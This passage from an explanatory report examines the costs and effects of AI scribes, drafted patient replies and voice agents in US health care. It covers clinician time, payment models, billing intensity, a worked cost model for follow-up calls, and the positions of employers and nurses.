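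These small gains fit what some clinicians report. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* wrote that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients". PreA's doctors had a much larger increase of about 15% per shift, but they worked in crowded hospitals with very short consultations.

### Evening work and longer replies

Scribes did not significantly reduce after-hours EHR work across the five centres. This work fell by 19.7 minutes per eight scheduled hours among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6.2 minutes among women, but barely changed among fully trained physicians. Rotenstein and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Rest is harder to measure, because audit logs don't show whether a clinician is resting or talking to a patient.

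When clinicians use drafted replies, some of the typing they save is offset by longer messages. Guo and colleagues report that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and physicians in the San Diego pilot also sent longer replies when drafts were available. Patients may appreciate the extra detail, but a clinic that wants to save staff time could tell the model to write shorter drafts, which would also suit the NYU staff who preferred them.

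### More messages from patients

No study seems to have tested directly whether faster or automated replies lead patients to write more. Patient messages increased sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high since, according to Hu and colleagues. This shows that people can get used to writing to their clinic, although the pandemic also made it harder to see a doctor in person.

The effect of faster replies might depend on a small group of patients. In *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders*, a study of older adults, about 8% of the people who sent messages wrote nearly 40% of them. If immediate answers led those patients to write a quarter more, and everyone else wrote the same amount, the clinic would receive about 10% more messages. These patients also had more illnesses, so some of the extra messages would probably be worth answering.

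The closest experiment is the Sichuan trial, which offered some patients a chatbot before their visit. When Chen and colleagues followed up over the next months, those patients were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a diagnostic test than patients who weren't offered it, but the drop in prescriptions had faded. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it may mean that a single conversation has a lasting effect on care. But everyone in the trial had already booked a visit, so it can't show whether a chatbot that is always available brings in people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

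Patients can also use LLMs to write their messages, which could lengthen exchanges on both sides. Something similar already happens in prior authorisation, where a US clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US organisation that assesses health technology, discussed this with health care executives in January 2026. Its *Administrative AI* (2026) quotes a health care provider who complained that "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." The institute concluded that AI may make each request cheaper for the organisation handling it but has not lowered costs for the system as a whole.

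### How payment changes the answer

Most US insurers pay a fee for each visit or procedure. Some add bonuses for good results, and others pay capitation, a fixed sum per patient however much care the patient uses. Suppose a clinic receives a $100 fee for each half-hour visit. If an agent saves a doctor an hour a week, the clinic can fill that hour with two more visits and earn another $200. If two patients cancel their visits because an education agent answered their questions, the clinic loses $200 unless other patients take the slots.

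Under capitation, the two extra visits bring in no income unless the clinic also registers more patients, while the two prevented visits free an hour without reducing income. Clinics paid per visit therefore have a reason to buy tools that shorten visits and avoid tools that prevent them. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) makes much the same argument and warns that spending will rise if insurers keep paying the old fee for visits that take less effort. A hospital with a fixed annual budget has little financial reason to treat more patients, because extra patients add costs but no income. Its managers are more likely to cut overtime or leave a post vacant, unless they are under pressure to shorten a waiting list.

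When doctors bill by time, a tool that saves time can reduce their income. For example, a doctor who uses LLM drafts to cut a portal exchange from six minutes to four loses the fee, because US billing codes require more than five minutes.

Capitation and bonuses don't guarantee that clinics will buy useful tools. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward them for keeping the total cost of care down. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition, and they used it to complement ordinary care. Most providers deal with several insurers that pay in different ways, so redesigning care for only some of their patients is impractical. PHTI's report draws on the opinions of invited executives, but the incentives it describes follow from the payment rules. The US government's ACCESS programme, which began in July 2026, will test payment by outcome for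 ten years.

### Higher bills for the same visits

Scribes also bring in money through more complete notes. US insurers pay more for visits documented as complex. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets fees in relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the resources each service takes. UCSF's summary of the study by Holmgren and colleagues reports that physicians who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more RVUs a week but had 2.8% more visits. Roughly half of the increase in RVUs therefore came from billing more per visit. The researchers could not tell whether these physicians provided more services, recorded their work more accurately or overstated its complexity. Insurers did not reject a larger share of these physicians' claims.

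The extra revenue came to $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Across the five centres it was $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. PHTI cites $1,004 a month from one health system, but this figure comes from a study of returns on the scribe made by the company Suki, so it is best treated as a vendor's claim. Extra billing of $167 a month would not by itself cover a scribe that cost $200 a month.

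Scribe companies increasingly advertise this revenue. *Policy brief*, a commentary on AI scribes, cites a 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Earlier marketing had focused on saving doctors' time.

Insurers say that hospitals' use of AI is making care more expensive. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimates that using AI to turn notes into billing codes may be tied to about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* found that hospitals increasingly recorded admissions as complex without the extra care that usually goes with complexity. For example, some hospitals diagnosed anaemia after childbirth much more often without a matching rise in treatment. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say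 they're losing the AI billing war*, reports a newer BCBSA estimate of $942 million in added costs through 2025.

The evidence for a link to AI is mainly timing. The publication DHInsights notes that the earlier research did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the insurers' charge unsubstantiated. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the change to older and sicker patients and cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the same billing codes, so fuller coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system.

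All of these organisations have money at stake. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of insurers surveyed by the consultancy PwC ranked clinics' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs. *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (Axios, 2026) reports that PwC expects medical costs in employers' insurance plans to rise by 9% in 2027, with these tools among the largest drivers. The forecast does not give AI's share of the 9%.

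Patients pay part of the extra cost through their share of the bill and higher premiums. Some insurers have responded by automatically lowering payments for visits billed as complex. PHTI warns that this may hurt clinics that never bought a scribe, which tend to be smaller and more rural. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a nationwide study of scribes and spending, which may show how much the tools add to it.

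Intake agents could raise bills in the same way. If an agent's report lists five problems where the doctor would have noted two, the doctor may deal with more of them and bill for a more complex visit. Only some of the patients with larger bills would get better care as a result.

### A cost account for follow-up calls

Besides the licence, a hospital has to pay for connecting the agent to the EHR, training staff, supervising the agent, handling escalations and correcting errors. PHTI also counts the cost of redesigning how staff work, and points out that returns are often late, uncertain and shared with organisations that did not pay for the tool.

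Suppose a hospital's nurses make 10,000 follow-up calls a year. Each call takes 12 minutes, including time to write notes, and a nurse costs $60 an hour, so the calls cost $120,000 a year. The hospital then gives the calls to a voice agent. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $2 per call | $20,000 |
| Integration and training | $60,000 spread over three years | $20,000 |
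| Supervision | A nurse spends 2 minutes checking each call | $20,000 |
| Escalations | A nurse calls back 30% of patients for 8 minutes | $24,000 |
| Errors | One call in 200 takes a nurse 2 hours to put right | $6,000 |
| Total | | $90,000 |

The hospital pays $40,000 a year in new bills and frees 1,167 hours of nurses' time, worth $70,000, so on paper it saves $30,000. The freed time saves or earns money only if the hospital cuts overtime, employs fewer nurses or gives them other work that brings in income. If the nurses spend the hours with patients on the ward, the hospital spends $40,000 more and its patients get more attention, which may well be worth the money.

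The result depends heavily on how much nurse time the calls need before and after the change. In the example, nurses spend about 4.4 minutes per call on checking and callbacks. At Mount Sinai, the nurses' part took 8.9 minutes, and at that rate the agent would cost $135,000, more than the nurses' own calls. But if the old calls had taken 20 minutes, as Mount Sinai's nurses estimated, they would have cost $200,000 and the agent would still save $65,000. Doubling the licence price would add only $20,000. The calculation leaves out rare but serious harm, and compensation for one injured patient could exceed several years of savings.

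Vendors advertise much larger gains. Hippocratic AI's website lists an average return of 12 times the investment, 30% fewer readmissions and a 360% increase in the capacity of chronic care teams, but gives no method for any of these figures. To earn 12 times its $40,000, the hospital in the example would need $480,000 in benefits, and nurses' time provides only $70,000. If each avoided readmission were worth $15,000, the agent would have to prevent about 27 of them to provide the remaining $410,000. That may be possible with 10,000 calls, but showing it would take a controlled trial. A hospital that earns a fee for each admission might even lose income from having fewer readmissions.

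A low price per hour of conversation also understates an agent's total cost, because it excludes staff time. In the example, nurses still spend an average of five minutes on every call the agent makes.

A full cost-effectiveness analysis would compare all these costs with the health that patients gained or lost. The trials described so far don't allow that comparison because they mostly report minutes, ratings or revenue. Rotenstein and colleagues warn that their revenue figures cannot replace a cost-benefit analysis, because the price of buying and installing scribes varies.

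### The employers' case

Hospitals and vendors argue that there are too few clinicians for the work. The AHA expects AI tools to reduce documentation time, expand appointment capacity and make staff more satisfied. Hippocratic AI writes on its website, "Every health system has more patients to reach than hands to reach them." The company says follow-up calls and screening reminders don't happen when staff are stretched, and that an agent can handle them.

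Estimates of the shortage vary widely. *Hippocratic AI*, Parikh and Arastu's profile of the company for investors, gives a projected shortage of more than 500,000 registered nurses in the US as of 2025 and later a predicted shortage of 63,000 by 2030. But many hospitals do struggle to fill posts, which can leave no one to call patients.

This is a good argument for better access to care, but it weakens the claim that agents reduce clinicians' work. If no nurse had been making the 10,000 calls in the example, the agent would cost the hospital the full $90,000 and create 833 hours of new work for nurses, who would check the calls, ring patients back and correct mistakes. A clinician quoted by PHTI complained that AI which needs a clinician's approval "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians". The extra work is worthwhile if the calls find patients who need help, but the hospital then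 needs more nursing time.

### The nurses' case

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, has protested against hospitals' use of AI, which it sees as a threat to nurses' jobs and professional judgement. Hippocratic AI says its agents support clinical teams and "never replace" them, but its founder, Munjal Shah, has described the strategy as shipping "a colonoscopy preoperative nurse", followed by similar nurses for other conditions. A hospital can reduce its nursing staff without dismissals by leaving posts empty when nurses retire. The trials of these agents have not tracked staffing, so they provide no evidence on whether the agents reduce the number of nurses employed.

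The nurses who remain may also have a harder job. Suppose a nurse handles 60 calls a day: 40 simple ones that take 4 minutes each and 20 difficult ones that take 12. An agent takes over the simple calls, which frees 160 minutes. If the manager fills that time with difficult calls from other nurses' lists, the nurse handles 33 difficult calls a day instead of 20. The working day is as long as before, but the total number of calls has nearly halved, which a manager could mistake for a lighter load. NASA-TLX scores for the whole shift would be more likely than call counts to show the strain.

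Nurses also worry about who is responsible for the machine's errors, as those in Tianjin did. Financial pressure makes this worse, since the easiest way to save more money on follow-up calls is to give nurses less time to check each one. A hospital that allows two minutes per call accepts that some errors will be missed, and it would be unfair to blame the nurse for all of them. Hospitals and unions could agree in advance on a minimum checking time and on the hospital's responsibility for errors that a nurse could not have found in that time.
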